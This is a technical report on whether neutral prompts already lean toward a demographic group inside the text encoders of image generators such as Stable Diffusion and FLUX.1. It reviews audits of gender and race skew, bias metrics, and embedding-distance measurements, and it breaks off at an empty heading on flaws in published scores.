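# Implicit language bias in text encoders: do neutral prompts already lean toward a demographic group?

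## How a prompt becomes an image, and where a lean could enter

Text-to-image generators are machine-learning systems that make a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Two widely used examples, Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. When a prompt mentions a person but not their gender or race, the pictures often show mostly one group. *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion produced mostly white men for the prompts "An image of a computer programmer" and "An image of a confident person".

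Before any drawing starts, a network called the text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers (vectors), known as its embedding. If the embedding of "an image of a doctor" is closer to that of "an image of a male doctor" than to that of "an image of a female doctor", then the embedding that guides the drawing leans male, even though the prompt's wording is neutral. Li and colleagues call this implicit language bias.

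This report defines four terms here because the literature uses several words for each. A neutral prompt names no sensitive attribute, as in "an image of a doctor". An attribute prompt is the same sentence with a demographic word added. A lean means that the neutral prompt's text embedding is closer to one group's attribute prompt than to another's. A skew means that the groups appear in unequal shares of the images when the generator runs many times on the neutral prompt.

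### From words to vectors

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. CLIP, the encoder that most of this research concerns, has a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. Radford, Kim and colleagues, who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), capped the text at 76 tokens and added start and end markers. Each token begins as a vector, and a stack of layers (12 in the base version) then mixes information between positions.

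The mixing lets each position draw only on itself and the positions before it. The vector at "doctor" includes information from "an image of a" and, in an attribute prompt, from "female". The vector at the end marker can draw on the whole sentence, which is why Radford and colleagues use it to summarize the text.

### Why CLIP might tie "doctor" to men

CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each training batch contained 32,768 pictures and their captions. The encoders were trained to produce embeddings in which each caption has a high cosine similarity with its own picture (the two vectors point nearly the same way) and a low one with every other picture in the batch.

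Gender can help with matching captions to pictures, even though the task isn't about gender. If most pictures captioned "doctor" show men, placing the caption's embedding somewhat toward pictures of men will bring it nearer its own picture on average. But the same training also pushes the caption away from every other picture in the batch, and many of those show men too. So a lean is reasonable to expect from lopsided data, but the training objective doesn't guarantee one. OpenAI's data collection doesn't rule one out either. Radford and colleagues searched for 500,000 terms and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, which evens out the topics but not who appears in the pictures for a given topic.

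In their paper, CLIP's developers reported early evidence that some association of this kind had formed. They ran CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress, using labels that commercial image-recognition services had returned for the same photographs. CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately to men, and labels about hair and appearance disproportionately to women. It attached only four occupations more often to women. Three were variants of "newsreader", and the fourth was "judge", which hardly fits the stereotype. This test matched pictures to words, whereas a lean in a neutral prompt is an association between pieces of text, so the result makes such a lean more likely but doesn't measure it.

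In *FAIRT2V*, a study of video generators, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation that CLIP absorbed skewed correlations between occupations and gender from socially imbalanced data. Establishing this requires examining the data as well as the encoder.

### One vector or many

A text encoder can output its result in two forms. The pooled vector is a single list of numbers for the whole prompt. In CLIP, it comes from the end marker and is then projected into the space shared with images. The token vectors are a sequence, with one vector for each position. Generators differ in which they use. The first three rows below follow the comparison in *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). The last follows *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025). Greenberg worked out the design of FLUX.1 from its source code because the developers had published no technical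 description. OpenCLIP is an open re-creation of CLIP, and T5 is a language model from Google.

| Generator | Text encoder | Token vectors | Pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | yes, 768 numbers each | no |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | yes, 1,024 numbers each | no |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | yes, 2,048 numbers each | yes, from OpenCLIP |
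| FLUX.1 | T5 and CLIP | yes, from T5 | yes, from CLIP |

According to *FullFlow* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 also mixes the two forms, using T5 and CLIP encoders. *oboro* (2025) notes that some newer generators add language models such as Gemma.

A lean in CLIP's pooled vector is in an input that FLUX.1 receives but Stable Diffusion 1.5 does not. Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives the whole sequence of vectors, in which the end marker's vector is one of many and hasn't gone through the final projection. The pooled vector and the sequence are related, but a measurement of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

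FLUX.1 also uses T5, which learned from text alone, so any lean in T5 can't have come from captioned photographs. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) alters only the pooled CLIP vector in FLUX.1, on the grounds that this vector holds global attributes, including demographics, while T5 governs fine-grained linguistic structure. Altering the CLIP vector may well be enough to steer the output, but T5 could still contribute to the skew, since it also processes the word "doctor".

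### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion's basic design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). To save computation, the generator works on a compressed version of the picture. In Stable Diffusion 2, the compression shrinks each side eightfold, so a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, according to the model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

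Generation starts with that grid full of random noise. The denoising network estimates the noise in the grid, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, typically tens of times. A decoder then turns the finished grid into a picture in one pass.

The prompt gets in through cross-attention, a set of layers inside the denoising network. Each location in the half-finished picture produces a query vector $Q$, and each token vector from the text encoder produces a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer computes

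$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each location matches each token, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each location then receives a weighted mix of the values. In effect, as *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) puts it, the weights settle which aspects of the prompt influence which regions of the image. The locations where a face is forming can draw heavily on whatever the vector at "doctor" contains, including any hint of gender. FLUX.1 does something similar with a joint attention over text and image together, and Greenberg's account has the outputs of both its text encoders staying constant from the first step to the last.

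Most generators strengthen the prompt's influence with a trick from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the prompt at random, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. At each step of generation the network then makes two predictions, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z)$$

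Here $z$ is the noisy grid, $c$ the prompt's embedding, $\epsilon$ the predicted noise and $w$ the strength of guidance. Raising $w$ improves the individual pictures but reduces the variety among them.

The loss of variety could also affect skew. Suppose pictures differ only in whether the doctor is a man or a woman, and the network would draw men 60% of the time with the prompt and 50% without it. The idealized rule that guidance imitates multiplies each group's share by the ratio of those two probabilities, raised to the power $w$. The men's share rises from 60% to 69% at $w=1$ and to about 84% at $w=3$. Ho and Salimans warn that a real network's predictions need not correspond to any such rule, so nobody should expect these exact numbers. But an increase in the men's share is plausible, wherever the 60% came from.

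Zhong and colleagues make a related argument about the text embedding. Guidance injects the same embedding at every step, so they expect a gender lean in it to strengthen over the steps. That could be right, but everything else in the embedding is injected just as often, and repetition alone doesn't determine which parts most affect the image. Researchers also disagree about when the person's apparent gender takes shape. Zhong and colleagues place it in the early steps, while *LightFair* (2025), which studies Stable Diffusion, places attribute-dependent detail in the later ones. They studied different kinds of generator, so both may be correct.

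### The precedent in word vectors

Researchers suspected that text embeddings carry gender before these generators existed. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a version of word2vec trained on Google News articles. Word2vec assigns each word one vector based on the words around it, and the differences between vectors capture relationships between words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". The vector for "doctor" was closer to "man" than to "woman", and US crowd workers judged that the associations matched common stereotypes.

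Two points in that paper also apply to prompts. First, unequal distances suggest bias, such as "nurse" being closer to "woman" than to "man". Closeness to "woman" alone proves little, because all three words refer to people and "nurse" is also fairly near "man". Second, an embedding can pick up an association that simple phrase counts hide or even reverse. In written English, "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because people tend to leave the expected case unsaid. Counting these phrases would suggest that nurses are usually male, but the vector for "nurse" was closer to "female".

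Li and colleagues extended the question to image generators in a preprint published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in April 2025. They ask whether implicit language bias exists when the prompt contains no explicit sensitive attribute. They credit others with having already observed that generators seem to take demographic assumptions from their language component. To this they added two separate quantities, "language bias" for the embeddings (the lean, in the vocabulary above) and "diffusion bias" for the pictures (the skew), so that researchers can compare them.

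It is natural to extend research on bias in word vectors to prompts, but the findings don't automatically carry over. Word2vec gives "doctor" one fixed vector learned from text, while CLIP computes new vectors for each sentence and was trained to match text with images. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) point out in *Bias Begets Bias* that prompts have a practical advantage, because a neutral prompt can be compared directly with versions that name an attribute. This avoids Bolukbasi and colleagues' assumption that one direction in the vector space stands for gender.

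### Where a skew could come from

The text encoder is the obvious place for a lean to enter. Stable Diffusion 1.x keeps its CLIP encoder frozen, meaning that training changed the denoising network but not the encoder, so any lean CLIP already had carried over into the generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1 all use CLIP ViT-L, so they share whatever lean it has, and any difference between their skews must come from something else.

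A lean could also enter through the denoising network. It was trained on its own captioned pictures, and it could exaggerate a small lean in the text, which is what *LightFair* reports for Stable Diffusion. *LightFair* also observes that the network shows very little bias when the prompt specifies the attribute, and takes this as a sign that the bias starts in the text. That seems to me weak evidence at best, because a prompt for "a female doctor" already specifies the gender, so it can't show how the network behaves when the prompt doesn't.

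The encoder and the denoising network may be trained on different data. An imbalance in the training images could make either or both lean toward one group. Finally, a person or a program may change the prompt before it reaches the encoder. Sambandham and Schön list manually adding diversity cues among the existing remedies. If the rewritten prompt contains "female", it is an attribute prompt, whatever the user typed, and the lean of the original sentence no longer matters much.

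A lean in the text embedding and a skew in the pictures are separate facts, and either could exist without the other. A generator could have no text encoder and instead identify each occupation by an arbitrary code number, which has no demographic lean. But if 80% of the training pictures labelled with the code for "doctor" show men, a network that learns its data faithfully will draw men about 80% of the time. Ho and Salimans's experiments used generators of roughly this sort, which take a class label in place of a sentence. Conversely, an embedding might sit slightly nearer the male version of a prompt, but if the denoising network never learned to use that difference, it would not affect the pictures.

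When a generator has both biased embeddings and unbalanced training pictures, either could produce the skew in its images. Kuchlous and colleagues run into this problem with Stable Diffusion 2.1. To separate their effects, a researcher has to change either the embeddings or the training pictures while holding the other fixed.

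## Audits: who appears in images made from neutral prompts

An output audit is the simplest way to study skew. A researcher runs a generator many times on neutral prompts, labels the people in the pictures by demographic group and counts each group. This requires no access to the text encoder or the denoising network, so it works on closed commercial systems as well as models anyone can download.

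### Scoring the skew

Li and colleagues call their measure of skew BiasScore. For a keyword $c$ such as "doctor", let $k$ be the number of groups and $p_i$ the share of images that show group $i$. Then

$$\text{BiasScore}(c) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(p_i - \frac{1}{k}\right)^2}$$

If the prompt "an image of a doctor" produces 90 images of men and 10 of women, the men's share is 0.4 above an equal share of 0.5 and the women's is 0.4 below. Both squared differences are 0.16, so their mean is also 0.16, and the score is its square root, 0.40. With two groups, the score is always the distance of either group's share from 0.5, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. Auditors can also choose a target other than equal shares. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), for example, uses US demographic data as its reference.

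BiasScore doesn't show the direction of the skew, so 90 women and 10 men score 0.40, the same as 90 men and 10 women. Its maximum depends on the number of groups (0.50 for two, 0.43 for four), so gender and race scores are hard to compare. Chance also raises the score, because a sample rarely splits exactly evenly. A perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.04 on average with 100 images per prompt, and about 0.12 with ten.

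An audit can give very different results depending on whether it scores each prompt and then averages the scores, as Li and colleagues do, or pools all the images first. If a generator draws every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man, pooling equal numbers of nurse and surgeon images gives an even gender split, but the average BiasScore is 0.50.

### Labelling people who don't exist

Auditors label the images using face classifiers, vision-language models (which answer questions about an image) or people. All three record perceived gender, meaning how the figure looks to the labeller. A generated person has no gender identity that a label could misstate, so one of the usual objections to labelling faces doesn't apply, but the categories are still crude.

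In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, to label the gender of people in generated images. They cut each person out of the image first, so that a background such as a kitchen or workshop would be less likely to affect the label. The model's labels matched human labels on 228 of 229 photographs. When the researchers added "nonbinary" as an option, the model applied it to only 332 of about 5.7 million detected people. That could reflect the generators, the labelling model or both, and it means we can learn almost nothing from these audits about people outside the two main categories.

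A face classifier that is accurate on real photographs may not be accurate on generated images. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used DeepFace, an open-source face classifier trained mainly on photographs. One of them checked 50 generated images by eye and agreed with the classifier on 48. The sample is small, but an error rate near 4% can't turn an even split into the 76% male share they report.

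Race is harder to label. DeepFace sorts faces into six categories, such as "white" and "Latino Hispanic", whose boundaries are social conventions. Some auditors measure skin tone instead, but lighting and makeup affect the measurement. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, corrected the colors using the background of each image and excluded eyes, lips and eyebrows. The measurement still included blush on the cheeks, which the generators put mostly on women. Race labels and skin tone measurements can also give different results. DeepFace classified about 96% of the faces from each of the two generators as white, yet one generator produced clearly darker skin on average.

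### Open models: men by default

Girrbach and colleagues tested 3,217 neutral prompts covering 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. They wrote each prompt in five versions, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". They made 40 images of each version, or 200 per prompt, with each of five models, two from the FLUX family and three from Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. After they removed images with no person, no clear gender, or both men and women, 2,293,295 of the 3.2 million remained.

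Prompts for most occupations produced almost only men, and prompts that just put a person in a place also produced far more men than women. Prompts about objects were the least skewed, with women's share most often around 40%. Women were the majority mainly for stereotypically feminine subjects, such as baby care (88% women) and nursing jobs (96%), compared with 3% for mowing and 1% for construction jobs.

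Girrbach and colleagues compared the images with US workforce figures for 365 occupations and found that the generators often exaggerate the labor market's gender imbalances rather than simply copy them. The images exaggerated the majority in 79% to 88% of male-majority occupations, depending on the model, but in only 41% to 63% of female-majority ones. The generators therefore seem to have two tendencies, one to exaggerate stereotypes in both directions and another to add men across all occupations.

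Gupta and Brown's audit shows the second tendency. They used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, ten of which they classed as historically male and ten as historically female. In their US reference figures, women hold about half the jobs when averaged over the 20 occupations, but 76.4% of the images showed men. Even for the historically female occupations, 57.6% of the images showed men. Women are 82% of US social workers, but only 22% of the social workers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's images.

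Their data also show why one number isn't enough. The male share fell from 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but the distance from 50%, averaged across occupations, was 0.29 in both. This is the same measure as BiasScore. The newer model generates more women overall, mostly in occupations that people already associate with women, while its pilots are 98% male, compared with at most 88% in the earlier models.

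In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) studied fewer subjects in more detail. They asked six open models for portraits of five hospital professions, with either no qualifier or one of "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" and "neutral" before "portrait". They made 100 images for each combination, 15,000 in all, and labelled every one by hand. They found no androgynous figures and had to replace only 68 images, which showed either no person or both a man and a woman.

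All six models drew every nurse as a woman under all five wordings. Surgeons were at least 92% male on average in five of the models. The sixth, FLUX.1-dev, drew 77% of its surgeons and 83% of its hospital directors as women, which contradicts the statement in the paper's abstract that all the models drew surgeons predominantly as men.

That is surprising, since Girrbach and colleagues found that FLUX's images of people at work mostly showed men. The two teams used different settings and different wording (a "portrait of" someone versus "a person working as" something), and nobody has tested which difference matters. For now, the finding that FLUX leans female shouldn't be generalized much beyond hospital portraits.

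### Closed models

Balestrio tested two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in late January 2026. The four minimal prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each system made 400 images per prompt.

The two systems leaned in opposite directions. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT's as men. Gemini was consistent across the four prompts, but GPT was not:

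| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5, men | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, men |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Pooling the four prompts understates GPT's gender skew. Its overall male share of 70.6% gives a BiasScore of 0.21, but scoring each prompt separately and averaging gives 0.32, because the women drawn for "someone" no longer offset the men drawn for "a human being". Race did not vary between prompts in this way. Both systems drew overwhelmingly white faces, and DeepFace labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian.

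A male default is therefore not universal. The counts don't establish that Google had adjusted its system and OpenAI hadn't. The systems differ in their training data, their tuning and how they process a prompt before generating an image, and most of this is secret.

*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, five of them closed, on scenes such as a car accident or an apartment fire. When the prompts specified nothing about the people, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders were men. Older people made up 8% of those in danger and 3% of the nearest bystanders, and people with dark skin made up 5% and 6%. Three vision-language models assigned the labels by majority vote. People checked 400 images, but the reported 88% agreement rate is for behavior labels, not for gender, age or skin tone.

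Tang and colleagues also made matched scenes without an emergency. Their gender score, which is equivalent to BiasScore when there are two groups, was 0.15 in the calm scenes and 0.27 in the emergencies. The emergency scores ranged from 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to about 0.45 for the two open models, FLUX.1-dev and a recent Qwen-Image. Gemini's low score may reflect a real improvement over the version Balestrio tested, or the newer version may still draw women by default, in which case an emergency that shifts the images toward men could bring it close to even. The score therefore doesn't show that Gemini's defaults are balanced in general. The sample is also small, with ten images per prompt for each model.

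There is less evidence on the newest closed systems. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. But they were studying attractiveness and named a sex and a racial, ethnic or national group in their prompts, so their images can't show whom these systems draw by default. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney (version unspecified) drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the occupation's name.

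### Changing words that aren't about gender

The hospital portraits are a good test of whether the rest of the prompt affects which gender a generator shows for an occupation, because Vandewiele and colleagues changed only one word at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of men across their five wordings. It leaves out nurses, who were always shown as women.

| Model | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Surgeon |
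|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 99–100 | 100 | 67–100 | 100 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 74–100 | 72–97 | 99–100 | 100 |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 73–100 | 15–72 | 66–100 | 100 |
| SDXL | 79–98 | 74–97 | 20–82 | 90–100 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 65–99 | 50–99 | 21–94 | 75–99 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 43–96 | 2–41 | 0–37 | 5–67 |

Adding "beautiful" to the prompt usually produced the most women. Adding "corporate" raised the share of men among FLUX's surgeons from 17% to 67%, but lowered it among HiDream's hospital directors from 72% to 25%. Even adding "neutral" lowered the share of men among those directors from 72% to 46%.

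Prompt wording had little effect on the gender of the people in Qwen-Image's pictures, except that "beautiful" changed a third of its paramedics from men to women. Wording had nearly as little effect on HunyuanImage's paramedics and surgeons, but it shifted the gender split of its cardiologists and directors by about 25 points. Both models process prompts with the same language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which might be relevant, but they also differ from the other four models in many other ways.

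Part of this rigidity could also be a ceiling effect. If a word halves the odds of drawing a man, a model that otherwise draws men half the time drops to 33%, which is easy to notice. A model that otherwise draws men 99.9% of the time drops only to 99.8%, a change that 100 images will almost never reveal. So the word "beautiful" may affect Qwen-Image in much the same way as the other models, but from a more extreme starting point.

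The choice of synonym can also matter, as GPT Image 1.5's results for "someone" show, but the word doesn't seem to have this effect in general. Girrbach and colleagues used "someone" as one of their five openings, and none of the five shifted the open models much toward either gender across all the prompts. The language of the prompt can also have an effect. *BAFIS* (2026) reports less gender skew for German occupation prompts than for English ones in most job categories, but an even stronger skew toward white faces.

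Gupta and Brown report that sensitivity to phrasing grew from one Stable Diffusion generation to the next. Their index, the standard deviation of the male percentage across five templates, rose from 9.6 to 13.3 points. But they made only 20 images per template. With so few images, chance alone would produce a spread of about 11 points for an occupation split evenly between men and women, if the images were independent. Much of the index could therefore be noise, so the rise is weak evidence that sensitivity grew.

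#### The pink hat

In *How Bias Binds* (2026), Li, Chang and Chen studied prompts in which the person wears or carries something, such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat". They argue that the associations of the occupation and the object combine, so a generator that is fairly balanced on "an assistant" can become skewed once the hat is added. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 36 professions and 200 images for each evaluation.

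The results are less one-sided than the example suggests. On the paper's measure, where 0 means balanced, the average skew was 0.69 both with and without the added objects. With the objects, skew rose from 0.26 to 0.35 for assistants and from 0.59 to 0.68 for secretaries, but fell from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses and from 0.96 to 0.69 for mechanics. This is what one would expect if different objects have different effects, increasing some skews and reducing others. An average over many objects hides both changes.

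The labelling is also a problem, because Li, Chang and Chen measured gender with CLIP ViT-L, from the same family of encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses to encode its prompts. If CLIP associates pink with women, it may label a person in a pink hat as a woman partly because of the hat. Cropping the image wouldn't help, since the hat is on the person's head.

#### Searching for the worst prompts

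*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such words. A language model writes a prompt token by token, with instructions not to reveal gender or race. At each step, small classifiers attached to the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network estimate how likely each candidate prompt is to produce, for example, an image of a man. The search keeps the candidates that score well on both that probability and natural wording. The researchers then discard prompts that reveal the attribute and label new images generated from the rest.

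Prompts that the language model wrote without this guidance produced 69% men. The search raised this to 91% when it targeted men, and produced 66% women when it targeted women. It raised the share of Black people from 6% to 27%, so it was much less able to overcome the default toward white faces. Images of an "artist" were 58% male with no description, 79% male with "focusing intently" added, and 84% female with "ethereally beautiful" added.

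Some of these prompts are neutral only in a strict sense. One published example describes an engineer in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl". Another describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being" and should have failed the filter. The search is also designed to find extremes, so its percentages show how much ordinary-sounding words can skew the images, not what typical users will see.

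Its most useful result is that a model's measured gender balance can depend on the prompt list. Plitsis and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned to be fair. It produced 49% men on a standard list of occupation prompts, but 76% on prompts from the search. The original model also looked balanced on the standard list, at 53% men, because occupations shown mostly as men offset those shown mostly as women.

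#### Moving the person somewhere else

In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) kept the occupation fixed and changed the setting. For example, a prompt might describe a doctor with no context, examining a patient, or exercising in a park. They wrote 1,656 prompts for 92 occupations and made 66,240 images with FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image.

For the occupations Kolli and colleagues list, gender hardly changed with the setting named in the prompt. Across settings, dancers were women in at least 98% of images from every model, nurses were women in 99%, and mechanics were men in at least 94%. But they chose these cases to illustrate persistence, and nearly all of them are close to 100% one gender. An occupation that starts near 60% would be a better test of whether setting affects gender.

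Their main finding is that images became more uniform in unrelated settings, based on a score that covers 30 attributes, from clothing to camera angle. This holds only when they pool all the occupations, where the score rises from 0.45 to 0.50. Within a single occupation, it falls on average from 0.72 to 0.69. Unrelated settings therefore made different occupations look more alike, without making each occupation more stereotyped.

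Together with the hospital portraits, this suggests that words about a person's looks or manner shift the gender of the people shown more readily than words about location do. The studies used different prompts and mostly different occupations, so we still lack a direct comparison.

### What counting leaves out

Images can show two groups equally often and still depict them differently. For *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images from the same starting noise, changing only "man" to "woman" in the prompt. The men tended to be doing the job, while the women tended to pose for the camera. Alvero and colleagues found that, in every generator they tested, faces from prompts naming White people scored as more attractive than faces from prompts naming Black people on both of their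 main automated measures. BiasScore would not detect either difference.

The larger problem in identifying what causes the skew is that an audit examines only the finished images. Comparing model versions doesn't solve this. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 use different text encoders, yet their male shares in Gupta and Brown's audit were almost identical, at 77.0% and 77.3%. SDXL shares one of its encoders with version 1.5, and its male share was 81.0%. This pattern doesn't establish that the encoder has little effect, because each release also changed the denoising network and its training, and two encoders trained on similar web data could have similar leans.

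Experiments that vary the wording of a prompt come somewhat closer to isolating the text encoder's role. In an open model run locally, with no hidden rewriting of the prompt, a word can affect the picture only through the text encoder. So when "beautiful" changes who appears, a difference in the embedding must have caused the change. This doesn't show that the embedding of "a surgeon" already leans male, because the denoising network could have learned to draw surgeons as men from its own training images, and the counts would look the same.

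## Measuring the text: embeddings with and without attribute words

Researchers can measure whether a neutral prompt leans toward a demographic group without generating any pictures. They need only the text encoder, which is public for most open generators. The calculation is simple, but the result is easy to misread, and whether it predicts who appears in the pictures has to be tested separately.

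### Building and comparing the prompts

The researcher writes a neutral prompt and one attribute prompt per group, as Li and colleagues do with "an image of a doctor" and its male and female versions. The encoder turns the neutral, male and female prompts into vectors $f$, $f_m$ and $f_f$. The neutral prompt leans male when $f$ is closer to $f_m$ than to $f_f$. All three prompts mention a doctor and an image, so those parts of the meaning should mostly cancel out.

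Researchers build the prompts in different ways. Zhong and colleagues combine 16 occupations with a set of activities, such as "is writing a report", so that the result doesn't depend on a single sentence. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) take captions from existing image datasets, keep those that mention a "person" or "people" and no other word for a human, and replace that word with "woman" or "man" (or the plurals). Unlike inserting "male" before "doctor", this swap doesn't change the prompt's length.

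### Four measures

Li and colleagues use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the neutral vector to each attribute vector. With $k$ groups, their score for group $i$ and keyword $c$ is

$$\text{LBias}_i(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|f_j - f\| - \|f_i - f\|$$

A positive score means the neutral prompt is closer to group $i$ than to the groups on average. (Both published versions of the formula have the index $j$ in the last term, where $i$ belongs.) The formula works for any number of groups, so it could cover race as well as gender.

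Kuchlous and colleagues compare cosine similarities. In one analysis they take the difference,

$$\Delta(c) = \cos(f, f_m) - \cos(f, f_f)$$

and in another they take the ratio of the two similarities. A positive difference, or a ratio above 1, means a male lean.

These measures are closely related to LBias. If all the vectors have length 1, two vectors with cosine similarity $s$ are $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart. Writing $d_m$ and $d_f$ for the distances from the neutral prompt to the male and female versions, a little algebra gives

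$$\text{LBias}_m = \frac{\Delta}{d_m + d_f}$$

When the vectors have equal lengths, LBias and $\Delta$ always give the same direction of lean, though they can differ on which occupation leans most. Without equal lengths, the directions can differ too, because Euclidean distance depends on vector length and cosine similarity doesn't.

For their theoretical work, Kuchlous and colleagues also call a neutral prompt $\varepsilon$-close to a group if its distance from that group's attribute prompt is at most $\varepsilon$. This condition applies to each group separately, so a prompt can be $\varepsilon$-close to both men and women.

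Zhong and colleagues project the neutral prompt onto a gender axis, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with single words. For each occupation $o$, they subtract the female vector from the male one and scale the result to length 1, which gives a local gender direction $l_o$. They add up these directions, with more weight for occupations that have a larger lean, and scale the sum to length 1 again. The gender-leaning score $s_o$ is the projection of the neutral vector $f_o$ onto this shared axis $g$:

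$$s_o = \langle f_o, g\rangle, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_o w_o\, l_o}{\left\|\sum_o w_o\, l_o\right\|}, \qquad w_o = \frac{|\Delta_o|}{\max_{o'}|\Delta_{o'}|}$$

*LightFair* brings in pictures. Since CLIP places text and images in the same space, one can average the embeddings of many pictures of men in an occupation, do the same for women, and see which average is closer to the neutral text. With $\bar v_m$ and $\bar v_f$ for the two averages, the score is

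$$D(c) = \left|\,\cos(f, \bar v_m) - \cos(f, \bar v_f)\,\right|$$

*LightFair* also has a text-only version, which is simply the absolute value of $\Delta$.

### Twelve occupations in CLIP

Kuchlous and colleagues published CLIP's similarities for 12 occupations. The last column of the table below shows their figures converted to LBias toward men, assuming vectors of length 1.

| Occupation | Similarity to male version | Similarity to female version | $\Delta$ | LBias toward male |
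|---|---|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | +0.052 | +0.081 |
| chemist | 0.962 | 0.923 | +0.039 | +0.058 |
| chef | 0.954 | 0.918 | +0.036 | +0.051 |
| architect | 0.957 | 0.924 | +0.033 | +0.048 |
| biologist | 0.978 | 0.949 | +0.029 | +0.055 |
| professor | 0.968 | 0.950 | +0.018 | +0.032 |
| doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | +0.015 | +0.025 |
| teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | +0.015 | +0.025 |
| librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | +0.011 | +0.019 |
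| hairdresser | 0.951 | 0.958 | −0.007 | −0.012 |
| receptionist | 0.954 | 0.962 | −0.008 | −0.014 |
| nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 | −0.040 |

For "doctor", the distance to the male version is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.962}$, or about 0.276, and the distance to the female version is about 0.326. The average is 0.301, so LBias is 0.301 − 0.276, or +0.025 toward men. For "nurse", the distances are 0.313 and 0.232, so LBias is +0.040 toward women.

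The measures can produce different rankings. "Biologist" ranks fifth by $\Delta$ but third by LBias because both of its attribute prompts are unusually close to the neutral one, and when embeddings are that close, a given gap in cosine similarity corresponds to a larger gap in distance.

Kuchlous and colleagues also report how similar each neutral prompt is to the average of its two attribute prompts, which implies that "male doctor" and "female doctor" are about 0.29 apart. "Doctor" is 0.28 from one and 0.33 from the other, so the three prompts form a nearly equilateral triangle, and "doctor" does not lie on the line between the other two. Most of its distance from either attribute prompt comes from something the two attribute prompts share, presumably the extra word about gender.

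The lean is therefore a small difference between two much larger distances. Anything that makes "female" shift the embedding slightly more than "male" does could change the size of the lean or even reverse it.

### Flaws in the published scores

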